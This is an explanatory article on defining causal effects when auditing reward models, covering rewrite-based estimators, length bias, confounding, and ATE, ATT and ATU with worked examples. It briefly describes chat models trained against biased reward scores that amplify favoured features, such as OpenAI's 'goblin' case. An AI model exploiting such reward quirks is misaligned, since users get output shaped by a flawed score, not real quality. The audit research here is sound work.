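# Causal estimands for text attributes when auditing reward models

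## What does an audit of a reward model try to measure?

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train chat models or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Auditing a reward model means trying to find out which features of a response affect the score. Auditors typically choose a feature, such as length or cheerfulness, use a language model to rewrite responses so that this feature changes, and compare the scores of the two versions.

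Such a comparison belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same. In an audit, "effect" can mean several different quantities, so the same reward model can look strongly biased towards long answers on one calculation and close to neutral on another, even if both are done correctly.

### From preference pairs to scores

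The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that a person or an AI judge preferred and a response that the judge turned down. Nobody supplies target scores. Developers instead adopt a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward model $R$,

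$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the win probability of $y_1$ over $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss to minimise for each pair as $-\log\sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

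The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding an amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine $b(x)$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of the two starting points of its analysis. An auditor can compare the scores of two answers to the same cooking question, but not a cooking answer's score of 3 with a legal answer's score of 1, because the two scores have no common zero.

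The score also comes without reasons, which is why He and colleagues try to explain it. Preferred responses tend to differ from rejected ones in several ways at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BiasReducer* that a preferred response may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. The training loss falls if the model learns to reward either feature, whatever the judge cared about. A chat model trained against those scores will then produce more of whichever feature raised them.

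Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the company's audit, which compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI removed the signal and switched the personality off.

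A sound diagnosis should also come first because corrections can go wrong. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty in the reward, its answers got shorter as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

### One response, two scores

*RATE* (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) includes sample texts with their scores. One, a short answer from the long-form question-answering dataset ELI5, begins by claiming that aluminium foil in the hot sun will "definitely keep them form [sic] heating". The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.0786. The researchers then told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and the longer version scored 0.0954.

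Here the attribute $W$ is length, with $W = 1$ for a long response and $W = 0$ for a short one. Let $Y(1)$ be the answer in its long form and $Y(0)$ the same answer in its short form, identical in every other respect. Their scores, $R(x, Y(1))$ and $R(x, Y(0))$, are the potential outcomes, and the effect of length on this answer is the difference between them. The original is short, so its score of 0.0786 is exactly $R(x, Y(0))$. We don't observe $R(x, Y(1))$, because the longer version is a rewrite that may differ from the original in more than length.

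In medicine, a patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome can never be observed. A reward model can score any text at any time, but the auditor doesn't have an answer that is longer and otherwise the same, so a rewrite has to take its place. The rewrite in this case is imperfect because GPT-4o also corrected "form" to "from". The rise of 0.0168 therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of better spelling. Score changes caused by unintended edits, such as this spelling correction, are rewrite artifacts.

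Nobody audits a reward model on one answer about foil, so the next step is to average. Reber and colleagues define a reward model's responsiveness to an attribute as the average treatment effect (ATE),

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

the mean gap between the two potential outcomes over all prompts and responses in some population. This is an estimand, the quantity that a study sets out to learn. Averaging only over responses that already have the attribute (the ATT), or only over those that lack it (the ATU), gives other estimands, and these can take other values. An estimator is a procedure for getting at an estimand from data, such as "rewrite each response once, subtract, and take the mean". The number that comes out is the estimate. The distinction matters because a procedure can be precise, with a narrow margin of error, and still home in on something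 other than the intended estimand.

### Comparing different responses

The cheapest estimator needs no rewriting. An auditor takes a pile of scored responses, labels each one as having or lacking the attribute, and subtracts the means:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the responses with and without the attribute. As the pile grows, this naive difference settles on $\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$. Adding and subtracting one term splits that quantity in two:

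$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{everything that came along with it}}$$

The first part is the attribute's causal effect, averaged over the responses that have it. The second part is the gap in average reward that would remain if the attribute were removed from those responses. If the attribute is length, this is the gap between the originally long responses, after they are shortened, and the responses that were already short.

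Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points for sloppy typing and gives no weight to length. In the auditor's data, 10% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones are sloppy. The long responses lose 0.2 points on average and the short ones lose 0.8, so the naive difference in means gives an estimated length effect of 0.6 points, equivalent to a win probability of about 65%, although the true effect is zero. More responses from the same source would only make the 0.6 estimate more precise. If the long responses were sloppier instead, the same mechanism could hide a real preference for length.

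The free term $b(x)$ adds a second problem. If long responses mostly answer one kind of prompt and short responses another, the naive difference contains $\mathbb{E}[b(X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[b(X) \mid W=0]$, which training on preference pairs does not determine. Two reward models with identical win probabilities for every possible pair could therefore have different naive differences on the same data. The ATE avoids this problem because both potential outcomes share a prompt, so $b(x)$ cancels.

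OpenAI's goblin comparison held the task fixed, so differences between prompts could not confound it, but other differences between the outputs could. Outputs that mentioned goblins were presumably more whimsical in other ways too, and a reward signal for a nerdy persona might score whimsy highly with or without a goblin. The comparison is good enough for identifying which of many reward signals to suspect, but not for estimating how much the word itself added to the score.

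### A trial with a nearly known answer

The true effect of length on a real reward model is unknown, so a method for estimating it needs to be tested on a simpler model. Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. The classifier, a version of the small language model DistilBERT, also takes in text and returns a number, which measures how positive the text is. The length of a film review should barely change that number, provided that length and sentiment were not strongly correlated in the classifier's training data.

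The researchers sorted reviews from IMDB, the film website, into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative ones, and sampled from these groups to build eleven datasets of 9,148 reviews each. Half of the reviews in every dataset are positive and half are long. What changes from one dataset to the next is how closely the two go together. Four of the eleven steps show the pattern:

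| Share of positive reviews that are long | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative | Naive "length effect" if length did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 0 |
| 75% | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 | half the sentiment gap |
| 90% | 4,117 | 456 | 456 | 4,117 | four fifths of the sentiment gap |
| 100% | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 | the whole sentiment gap |

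The last column follows from arithmetic. If a classifier ignores length and a share $p$ of the positive reviews are long, the naive difference equals $2p-1$ times the gap between the average scores of positive and negative reviews. In the final dataset, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so comparing long with short reviews is the same as comparing positive with negative ones.

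Reber and colleagues ran three estimators on each dataset. The naive estimate changed a lot as the link grew stronger, although the classifier stayed the same. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares each review with one rewrite of it, stayed near zero but fell further below it as the link grew stronger. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original length, stayed near zero and did not drift.

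GPT-4o may sharpen the sentiment of whatever it rewrites, making praise more positive and complaints more negative, which would explain the decline in the single-rewrite estimate. Suppose this sharpening changes the score by $a$. Shortening a long positive review then raises its score by $a$, and lengthening a short negative review lowers its score by $a$. In both cases the estimated effect of length is too low by $a$. For long negative and short positive reviews it is too high by $a$, so the errors cancel when all four groups are the same size. As the link between length and sentiment tightens, the estimate tends to $-(2p-1)a$, where $p$ is the share of reviews that are long and positive or short and negative. Comparing one rewrite with another would remove the error because both texts have had the same sharpening. The choice of comparison can matter even for a single text. The foil answer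 scored 0.1041 when rewritten back to a short form, which gives a double-rewrite difference of −0.0087, compared with a single-rewrite difference of +0.0168.

A method that always returned zero would also pass the classifier test, so Reber and colleagues ran a second trial where they expected a positive effect, that of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. They used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and raised the share of helpful responses among the complex ones from half to all. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. Both rewriting estimates changed much less, and the double-rewrite estimate changed least. This stability is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, which this trial lacked, because an estimate can be consistently wrong. The trial does rule out the naive difference as a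 description of the reward model, because the difference changed while the reward model stayed the same, so it must partly describe the data.

### Does the length bias survive?

Researchers suspected that reward models reward length too much before *RATE*. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes the best-known source of this suspicion, 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of chat models against a reward model. In that work, a reward that depended only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. In the same year, Huang and colleagues removed the length-related part of the scores of 33 reward models, and the models' average on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, rose by 3.11.

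Reber and colleagues compared naive and double-rewrite estimates on several top-ranked reward models from RewardBench, using texts from IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer, and reported all effects relative to the spread of the scores. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness but smaller for sentiment, so naive comparison can understate an effect as well as inflate it. The researchers conclude from the length results that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations".

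NCSOFT built the reward model OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases of an earlier model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, including a length bias. The naive estimates suggest that the correction succeeded. The double-rewrite estimates show a smaller improvement on length, and they suggest that OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

The finding conflicts less with the work of Singhal and colleagues than it seems to. If long answers in the preference data are usually also more complete, training with length as the only reward can bring real gains even when the reward model rewards completeness and not length itself. The wording "mainly an artifact" is still stronger than the comparison supports, because an effect much smaller than the naive estimate may be well above zero, and all the reward models compared date from 2024 or earlier.

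Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double-rewriting procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, one of two later studies that tested length on other models. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of rival models, and produced a plain and a wordier version of each answer. Four reward models and three commercial language models then chose between the versions, and the wordier one won 60.1% of the time. The study also collected three human votes on each pair and described the mismatch on length between the models' choices and the human majority as substantial. So some preference for length remained after the correction for rewrite artifacts, at least for reward models all trained on Skywork's preference collection. The preference was modest, and with 100 questions, a single model's rate has a standard error of about five percentage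 points.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reward models can penalize length, whereas an older one rewarded it. For each school mathematics problem in the study, the researchers prepared a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. They then compared how often reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. The older model, built on DeBERTa, did so far more often when the correct solution was padded. Several recent models, including some near the top of the current RewardBench 2 ranking, did so less often, so padding alone could make them prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The paper attributes this to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. However, the researchers rewrote each solution only once, with a fairly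 small model, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy rewriting rather than length.

The same study shows how much a raw association can differ from a controlled comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the recent models, has a positive rank correlation of 0.267 between length and score on the responses of RewardBench 2, although Fein and colleagues count it among the models that have overcorrected against length. An auditor who saw only the correlation would conclude that the model over-rewards long answers, and would adjust it in the wrong direction. The results may differ partly because the controlled comparison used mathematics and the correlation used a wide mix of tasks. Pooling different prompts probably contributes as well. Among candidate answers to the same prompt, on a separate set of everyday requests, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in absolute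 size across the study's five reward models.

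## What does it mean to change one attribute of a text?

Studies of length bias have lengthened answers in different ways. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues paired a plain answer with a wordier one, and Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to nearly three times their length. All three report on "length", but their reward models scored different kinds of long text, which may explain part of the disagreement between their results. The studies also tested different reward models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the texts from that of the models.

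An auditor can change an attribute only by telling a language model to rewrite the text, so the wording of the instruction determines which change the audit measures. Reber and colleagues illustrate this with two instructions, one to make the response more helpful and one to make it more helpful by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". Given the shorter instruction, the language model might add information, but it might also put the steps in a better order, cut a digression or adopt a warmer tone. If a reward model rewards added information but not warmth, the longer instruction will probably yield the larger measured effect of helpfulness.

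### Several treatments under one name

Epidemiologists face this problem with treatments that come in several forms. In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) explains that we can't answer whether drinking fresh water kills without more detail. A swig from the Broad Street pump, the source of an 1854 cholera outbreak in London, could kill, but a swig from a clean pump would not. He recommends adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

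Consistency links the outcome observed under a treatment to the potential outcome for that treatment. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) examines an assumption behind consistency, that each treatment has only one version. Without that assumption, a potential outcome need not have a single value. In an audit, $Y(1)$ is the potential outcome for the answer with the attribute. If an answer can be made more helpful in five ways, $Y(1)$ has five candidate values, and the effect of helpfulness on that answer could have five values.

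VanderWeele and Hernán do not conclude that such effects are meaningless. One of their solutions is to fix in advance how often each version occurs and to define the effect for that mixture. A rewriter supplies a mixture of this kind. Let $Q_c(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the rewriter, given instruction $c$, turns the response $y$ into the text $y'$. Rewrite artifacts aside, the effect of adding the attribute to a response that lacks it is

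$$\tau_c(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q_c(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y')\big] - R(x,y).$$

Suppose that adding information to an answer raises its score by 1.2 and that adding encouragement lowers it by 0.2. If the short instruction leads the rewriter to add information half the time and encouragement the other half, the effect is 0.5. If the longer instruction leads it to add information nine times out of ten and encouragement the remaining time, the effect is 1.06, even though the reward model is the same. Replacing GPT-4o with another rewriter under the same instruction would change $Q_c$ too, so an audit's result depends on both the instruction and the rewriter.

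Not everyone accepts Hernán's demand for precision, and the standard example in epidemiology is obesity. Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of lowering people's weight on mortality depends on whether they exercise or have liposuction, so a claim about deaths from obesity needs to specify an intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this rule would let epidemiologists study interventions but not states such as obesity or high cholesterol, which they have long treated as causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* presents the structural causal model framework, which is also less strict. In that framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, and manipulation is only a convenient way to find out whether they do.

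That view makes "this reward model responds to helpfulness" a reasonable hypothesis before anyone has chosen an instruction, but it doesn't help much with measuring the response. A reward model takes a prompt and a text as input, so an auditor can't raise helpfulness by one unit as a separate input. To report that helpfulness adds 0.5 points, the auditor has to decide which texts count as more helpful, and Hernán advises specifying them.

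### A rule for recognising the attribute

Political scientists met the same difficulty in experiments where people read a text and then answer questions. Researchers usually want the effect of something many texts share, such as an attack on an opponent, rather than the effect of one particular text. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, define such an attribute with a codebook function $g$, a rule that takes a text and returns the attribute's value. To find out whether candidates gain from being lawyers, for example, a researcher could have people read each biography and mark the lawyers, search for the word "lawyer", or search for a longer list that includes "attorney" and "law school". Each rule sorts some biographies differently, so each defines a slightly different treatment.

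The attribute $W$ in an audit is a function of this kind. Reber and colleagues write it as $W(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, because the same recipe can be a helpful answer to a question about cooking and a useless answer to one about history.

Egami and colleagues argue that researchers should settle the rule for coding texts before they use it to estimate effects. Researchers usually develop a codebook by reading some of the data, and if they then estimate effects on the same data, the categories depend on which texts happened to go to which people. In their example, two of four people receive a treatment, and the answers fall into either two topics or four depending on which two are treated. Repeating the experiment would therefore change the list of things to measure, and the estimates would not be comparable. Researchers can also overfit, because someone who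 tries many rules will find one that produces an effect, and with text it is easy to justify almost any rule afterwards. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, half and half by default, then developing the rule on one part and using the other part once, to estimate the effect. The drawback is that each step has only half the data.

Auditors run the same risk when they adjust rewrite instructions. Reber and colleagues describe a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and clarifying the instruction. For example, GPT-4o often answered responses that were questions instead of rewriting them, so the researchers added a sentence telling it not to. Reading rewrites for such failures does no harm, but looking at the scores while choosing between instructions can make the results misleading. Suppose that a reward model does not respond to an attribute, and an auditor tries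 ten wordings and reports the one with the clearest effect. If the ten tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The tests use the same responses, so they are not independent and the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. If the reward model does respond to the attribute, picking the wording with the highest scores selects the version of the treatment that the model favours most. Setting aside some responses for developing the instruction, as Egami and colleagues do for codebooks, would avoid both problems.

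A rule that works on one collection of texts may also fail on another. Egami and colleagues give the example of right-wing populism in newspaper editorials, which would appear as affection for Donald Trump in the United States and distaste for the European Union in Britain. They advise comparing the sign of an effect in the two places, not its size. The same caution would apply to an audit of confident tone across legal questions and recipes.

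### The writer's property and the reader's

A text can have an attribute because its writer intended it or because its reader perceives it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) studies questions such as whether polite complaints get faster replies, and it separates three easily confused variables. $T$ is the property the writer intends, such as politeness. $\tilde T$ is the property the reader perceives, which is the one that influences how fast the reply comes. $\hat T$ is a label from a classifier or a word list, which researchers use because they can't observe $T$ or $\tilde T$.

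The effect of the property a writer intends has a clear meaning, because one could in principle tell some people to write politely and others not to. A rewrite instruction does this with a language model as the writer, so a rewriting audit captures the effect of the intended property. An attribute classifier captures a noisy version of the property a reader perceives. An audit in effect has two readers, the reward model that produces the outcome and the classifier or human annotator that supplies the label, and they may respond to different features of the text.

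Pryzant and colleagues prove that the writer's effect and the reader's effect are equal if three conditions hold. The text has to account for all the confounding between the perceived property and the outcome, every kind of remaining content has to occur both with and without the property, and readers have to perceive what writers intend. The last condition can fail in an audit. One of the sample texts from *RATE* begins "You feel sick, and you're tired" and then lists fever and a dry cough. When asked to make the text positive, GPT-4o returned "You're feeling under the weather and a bit tired", followed by the same symptoms. ArmoRM's score went from 0.09101 to 0.09153. The writer's intended sentiment changed, but few readers would call the new version positive, so the tiny difference in score is weak evidence that ArmoRM ignores sentiment.

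Classifiers have errors of a different kind, and Pryzant and colleagues work out what these do. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the share of texts labelled as having the property that readers perceive as lacking it, and $\epsilon_1$ the share of texts labelled as lacking it that readers perceive as having it. If both shares are the same for every kind of content, the effect computed from the labels is

$$\psi^{\text{proxy}} = \psi^{\text{reader}}\,\big(1 - \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1\big).$$

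If the classifier makes 10% errors in each direction, a true effect of 0.5 points would come out as 0.4. Label errors shrink the estimated effect but do not reverse it, provided that the classifier is better than chance, the property always helps or always hurts, and the researcher adjusts for the confounding parts of the text. In simulations with Amazon reviews, the estimates became unreliable once labels were less than 80% accurate.

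An auditor can use an instruction to make the change and a classifier to check it, which reveals mismatches between the two. The length instruction in *RATE* is relative, to make an answer longer or shorter, but a label such as "over 150 words" is absolute. Expanding a 40-word answer to 90 words follows the instruction, yet the answer still counts as short. Discarding such rewrites would limit the audit to responses that are easy to move past the threshold, and the reward model may score those differently from the rest.

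### Attributes that travel together

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer define a text's attributes with a codebook function that depends only on the text. If an advertisement attacks a candidate, it contains an attack even when a reader misses it. The writer's intentions matter only through the words on the page. Fong and Grimmer call such an attribute a latent treatment because researchers can manipulate it only by manipulating the text, which may also change other features. When another feature changes along with the attribute, so that no one can tell which of them affected the outcome, the two are aliased.

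One experiment that Fong and Grimmer discuss tested whether an appeal to ethnic identity would increase voter turnout. The comparison text encouraged recycling. Only the ethnic appeal mentioned voting and the month of the election, so higher turnout among its readers could come from the appeal to identity or from those mentions. Randomly assigning the two texts would not solve this, because randomisation makes the groups of readers alike but doesn't remove the other differences between the texts. Fong and Grimmer's percentages imply that the treatment may be aliased with something else in about 29 of 51 articles with text treatments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019.

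No one can rule out aliasing with every conceivable feature. Fong and Grimmer show this by copying the attribute and flipping its value for 20% of the texts in each group. The resulting feature correlates with the attribute and appears to affect the outcome, but nobody would want to hold it constant. Researchers therefore have to choose which features count as distinct from the attribute. For example, negative advertisements usually have a negative tone. Fong and Grimmer regard that tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

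The choice leads to two different estimands. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect, in which the attribute brings its usual companions. The same three researchers define the isolated effect in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2025), where the attribute changes and the rest of the text has the same distribution on both sides. Writing $V$ for everything in the response other than the attribute, and leaving out the prompt,

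$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P(V \mid W=1)}\big[R(1,V)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P(V \mid W=0)}\big[R(0,V)\big],$$

$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P^*}\big[R(1,V) - R(0,V)\big].$$

Here $P^*$ is a distribution that the researcher picks, for example that of all the texts in the collection. An invented example from Fong and Grimmer makes the difference concrete. Negative advertisements lower turnout, and the size of the drop depends on whether the advertisement focuses on policy:

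| Advertisement | Turnout if not negative | Turnout if negative | Share among non-negative ads | Share among negative ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy focus | 40% | 35% | one third | three quarters |
| Policy focus | 50% | 39% | two thirds | one quarter |

Half of all the advertisements focus on policy, so the isolated effect is the average of −5 and −11, a drop of 8 percentage points. The natural effect is the difference between the average turnout for negative advertisements, 36%, and for the others, 46.7%, which is a drop of 10.7 points. This drop is 2.7 points larger because negative advertisements in this example focus on policy less often, and advertisements without a policy focus bring out fewer voters whatever their tone.

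The naive difference converges to the natural effect as long as both groups of responses answer the same mix of prompts, so it is a good estimate of that effect but a poor estimate of the isolated one. Which effect an auditor should estimate depends on the attribute. In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues prefer the natural effect. Their example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so its effect without the emotion would be hard to interpret. Their 2025 example is a machine-written text that contains factual errors and is also inflammatory. Someone deciding whether to tackle the errors or the inflammatory language needs to know the effect of each without the other. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) give a similar pair, angry reviews and profane language, in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*. They try to separate such properties through the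 design of the study, whereas Lin and colleagues adjust statistically for the rest of the text.

Asking a rewriter to change one attribute and nothing else targets the isolated effect, but following that instruction literally can produce texts that nobody would write. In one film review in *RATE*, the reviewer claims to have raised the rating from 1 to 2 out of kindness and calls the film without a doubt the worst. The positive version calls it without a doubt the best but still gives it a 2. A reward model might score this version lower for the contradiction, which exists only because the rewriter left the rest of the review unchanged.

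### Making an answer longer

A text's length cannot change while everything else about the text stays the same. Suppose an answer makes five points in 100 words, and an auditor wants a 200-word version. If the new version still makes five points, it uses 40 words per point instead of 20 and is more long-winded. If it still uses 20 words per point, it makes ten points and is more informative. Because no 200-word version can keep both the number of points and the words per point, the auditor has to choose which one to hold fixed before "longer, but otherwise the same" has a definite meaning.

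Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to lengthen answers, so the added content depended on GPT-4o. One of their sample texts is a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives that begins "Smaller form factors available". The longer version keeps this entry and explains what sizes the drives come in. ArmoRM's score rose from 0.134 to 0.174, but some of that increase may be due to the explanation or the tidier layout rather than the length. Fein and colleagues instead padded mathematical solutions that were already correct, which added little besides words. A reward model that consistently favours informative answers and penalises repetition could therefore show a positive length effect in the first study and a negative one in the second.

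Fong and Grimmer give researchers two options for a feature that can occur only when the attribute is present. They can measure the feature and adjust for it, or make it part of the treatment. When the attribute is length, extra information is nearly such a feature, because a short answer can hold only so much. An auditor who chooses the first option would tell the rewriter to double the length by rephrasing, without adding facts, and would measure the effect of wordiness. One who chooses the second would ask for relevant detail and measure the effect of elaboration. Both estimands are sound, but reporting both as "the effect of length" hides the difference between them.

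### The missing text

Most methods in this field come from experiments on people, and audits of reward models need only part of them. Reading one version of a political message can affect how a person responds to another, so each participant usually sees only one text. Researchers assign texts at random to many participants and compare their average responses. Fong and Grimmer assume that each reader's response depends only on the text they saw, and that readers don't choose what to read.

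A reward model that scores one response at a time meets both assumptions automatically, because its score for a text does not depend on the texts it scored before, and the auditor chooses which texts it scores. An AI judge that compares two answers side by side is different, because its judgment of one answer depends on the other. With a reward model, the auditor also doesn't need to average over readers. If the auditor had an answer and its exact counterpart without the attribute, subtracting the counterpart's score from the answer's score would give the attribute's effect for that answer with no statistical error.

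Using more computing power to rewrite the same response a hundred times gives a precise average over the texts that this rewriter produces under this instruction, but those texts may all still differ from the original in more than the attribute. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that judging it is ultimately subjective, although they found it not too difficult in practice. Auditors have one advantage over researchers who study, for example, the effects of income on health. As Fong and Grimmer point out, every possible confounder is in the text, so a researcher who can think of one can measure it. An auditor who suspects that the rewriter adds bullet points can count them.

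### When the attribute does not apply

Some responses have no value on the attribute at all. In one conversation from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Reber and colleagues used for sentiment, someone asks how to fold clothes uniformly, and the response asks whether they want the clothes always the same size or perfectly square. The response is neither positive nor negative, but $W$ has only two values, and the response was labeled $W = 0$, negative sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, then rewrote the result to be negative. The final version asks whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

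If a binary sentiment attribute codes neutral responses as 0 along with negative ones, the estimate averages the effects of two different changes, from negative to positive and from neutral to positive. To make a neutral response about laundry positive, the rewriter has to invent an attitude towards laundry, and the reward model's score then reflects the oddness of that attitude as well as the sentiment.

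Factual answers cause a related problem, because their sentiment is hard to separate from what they claim. In another sample, GPT-4o made a list of vegetables and herbs more negative by changing "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. GPT-4o also changed what a criminal justice degree is "able" to provide to what it is "unable" to provide, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. These edits changed the facts, so a reward model that scores only accuracy could produce the same drops.

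An auditor could give the attribute a third value for neutral texts, or redefine 0 as "not positive". Either change would let a neutral text stay neutral in the return rewrite. Reber and colleagues check for such cases by reading and say they keep to datasets where the attribute is consistently well defined. Film reviews qualify because nearly all express a liking or a dislike. The estimated effect of sentiment then applies to film reviews, and an audit of a chat assistant that mostly answers questions about laundry and degrees would need a different attribute.

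## Over which responses is the effect averaged?

An auditor who has defined the attribute and written a good rewrite instruction still has to decide which responses to test. Bullet points may suit a software manual but spoil a condolence message. If a reward model scores the responses accordingly, the average effect of bullet points depends on the audit's mix of manuals and condolence messages.

### Three averages of one difference

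The ATE averages the gap between a response's two potential outcomes over all responses in a population. The ATT and the ATU average the same gap over only part of them:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

The names come from medicine, where the T in ATT stands for the treated, the people who took the drug, and the U in ATU for the untreated. In an audit, the treated responses are those that already have the attribute. To estimate the ATT, the auditor removes the attribute from these responses and subtracts each score without it from the score with it. To estimate the ATU, the auditor adds the attribute to the responses that lack it and subtracts in the same order. In both cases, a positive number means that the attribute raises the score. With perfect rewrites, the effect on any one response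 would be the same whichever version the auditor started from, so the ATT and the ATU could differ only because they cover different responses.

If $\pi$ is the share of responses that have the attribute, then

$$\text{ATE} = \pi\,\text{ATT} + (1-\pi)\,\text{ATU}.$$

Reber and colleagues compute the ATE by estimating the ATT and the ATU separately, then weighting them by the numbers of responses with and without the attribute. An audit that rewrites in only one direction estimates only one of the two. For instance, Fein and colleagues padded concise solutions to mathematics problems, so they measured the effect of padding on solutions that had none, which is an ATU. In work by He and colleagues, separate rewrites add and remove an attribute, after a step that judges whether the attribute applies to the response at all. The average therefore covers only the responses that pass that step.

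The three estimands would be equal if the attribute changed every score by the same amount. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), a review of ways to compare treated and untreated groups, notes that researchers often assume a constant effect and otherwise generally estimate an average over some population. The three estimands are also equal if effects vary but the attribute is equally common among responses where it helps and responses where it hurts. Neither condition is likely to hold for text, because writers tend to use bullet points where they think bullet points work.

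### A worked example with bullet points

Take 100 responses, half of them technical and half casual. Bullet points appear in 40 of the technical responses and 10 of the casual ones. The reward model likes them in technical responses and dislikes them in casual ones:

| Kind of response | Number with bullets | Number without | Score without bullets | Score with bullets | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
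| Technical | 40 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Casual | 10 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The three estimands follow from counting how many responses of each kind enter the average:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{50(1.0) + 50(-0.5)}{100} = +0.25$$

$$\text{ATT} = \frac{40(1.0) + 10(-0.5)}{50} = +0.70$$

$$\text{ATU} = \frac{10(1.0) + 40(-0.5)}{50} = -0.20$$

Half of the responses have bullets, so the ATE is halfway between the other two. An auditor who only removes bullets will find that they raise the score by 0.70, and one who only adds them will find that they lower it by 0.20. Both would be right about the responses they tested. A third auditor might rewrite in both directions and average the raw score changes, −0.70 and −0.20, forgetting to flip the sign for removals. The result, −0.45, is none of the three estimands.

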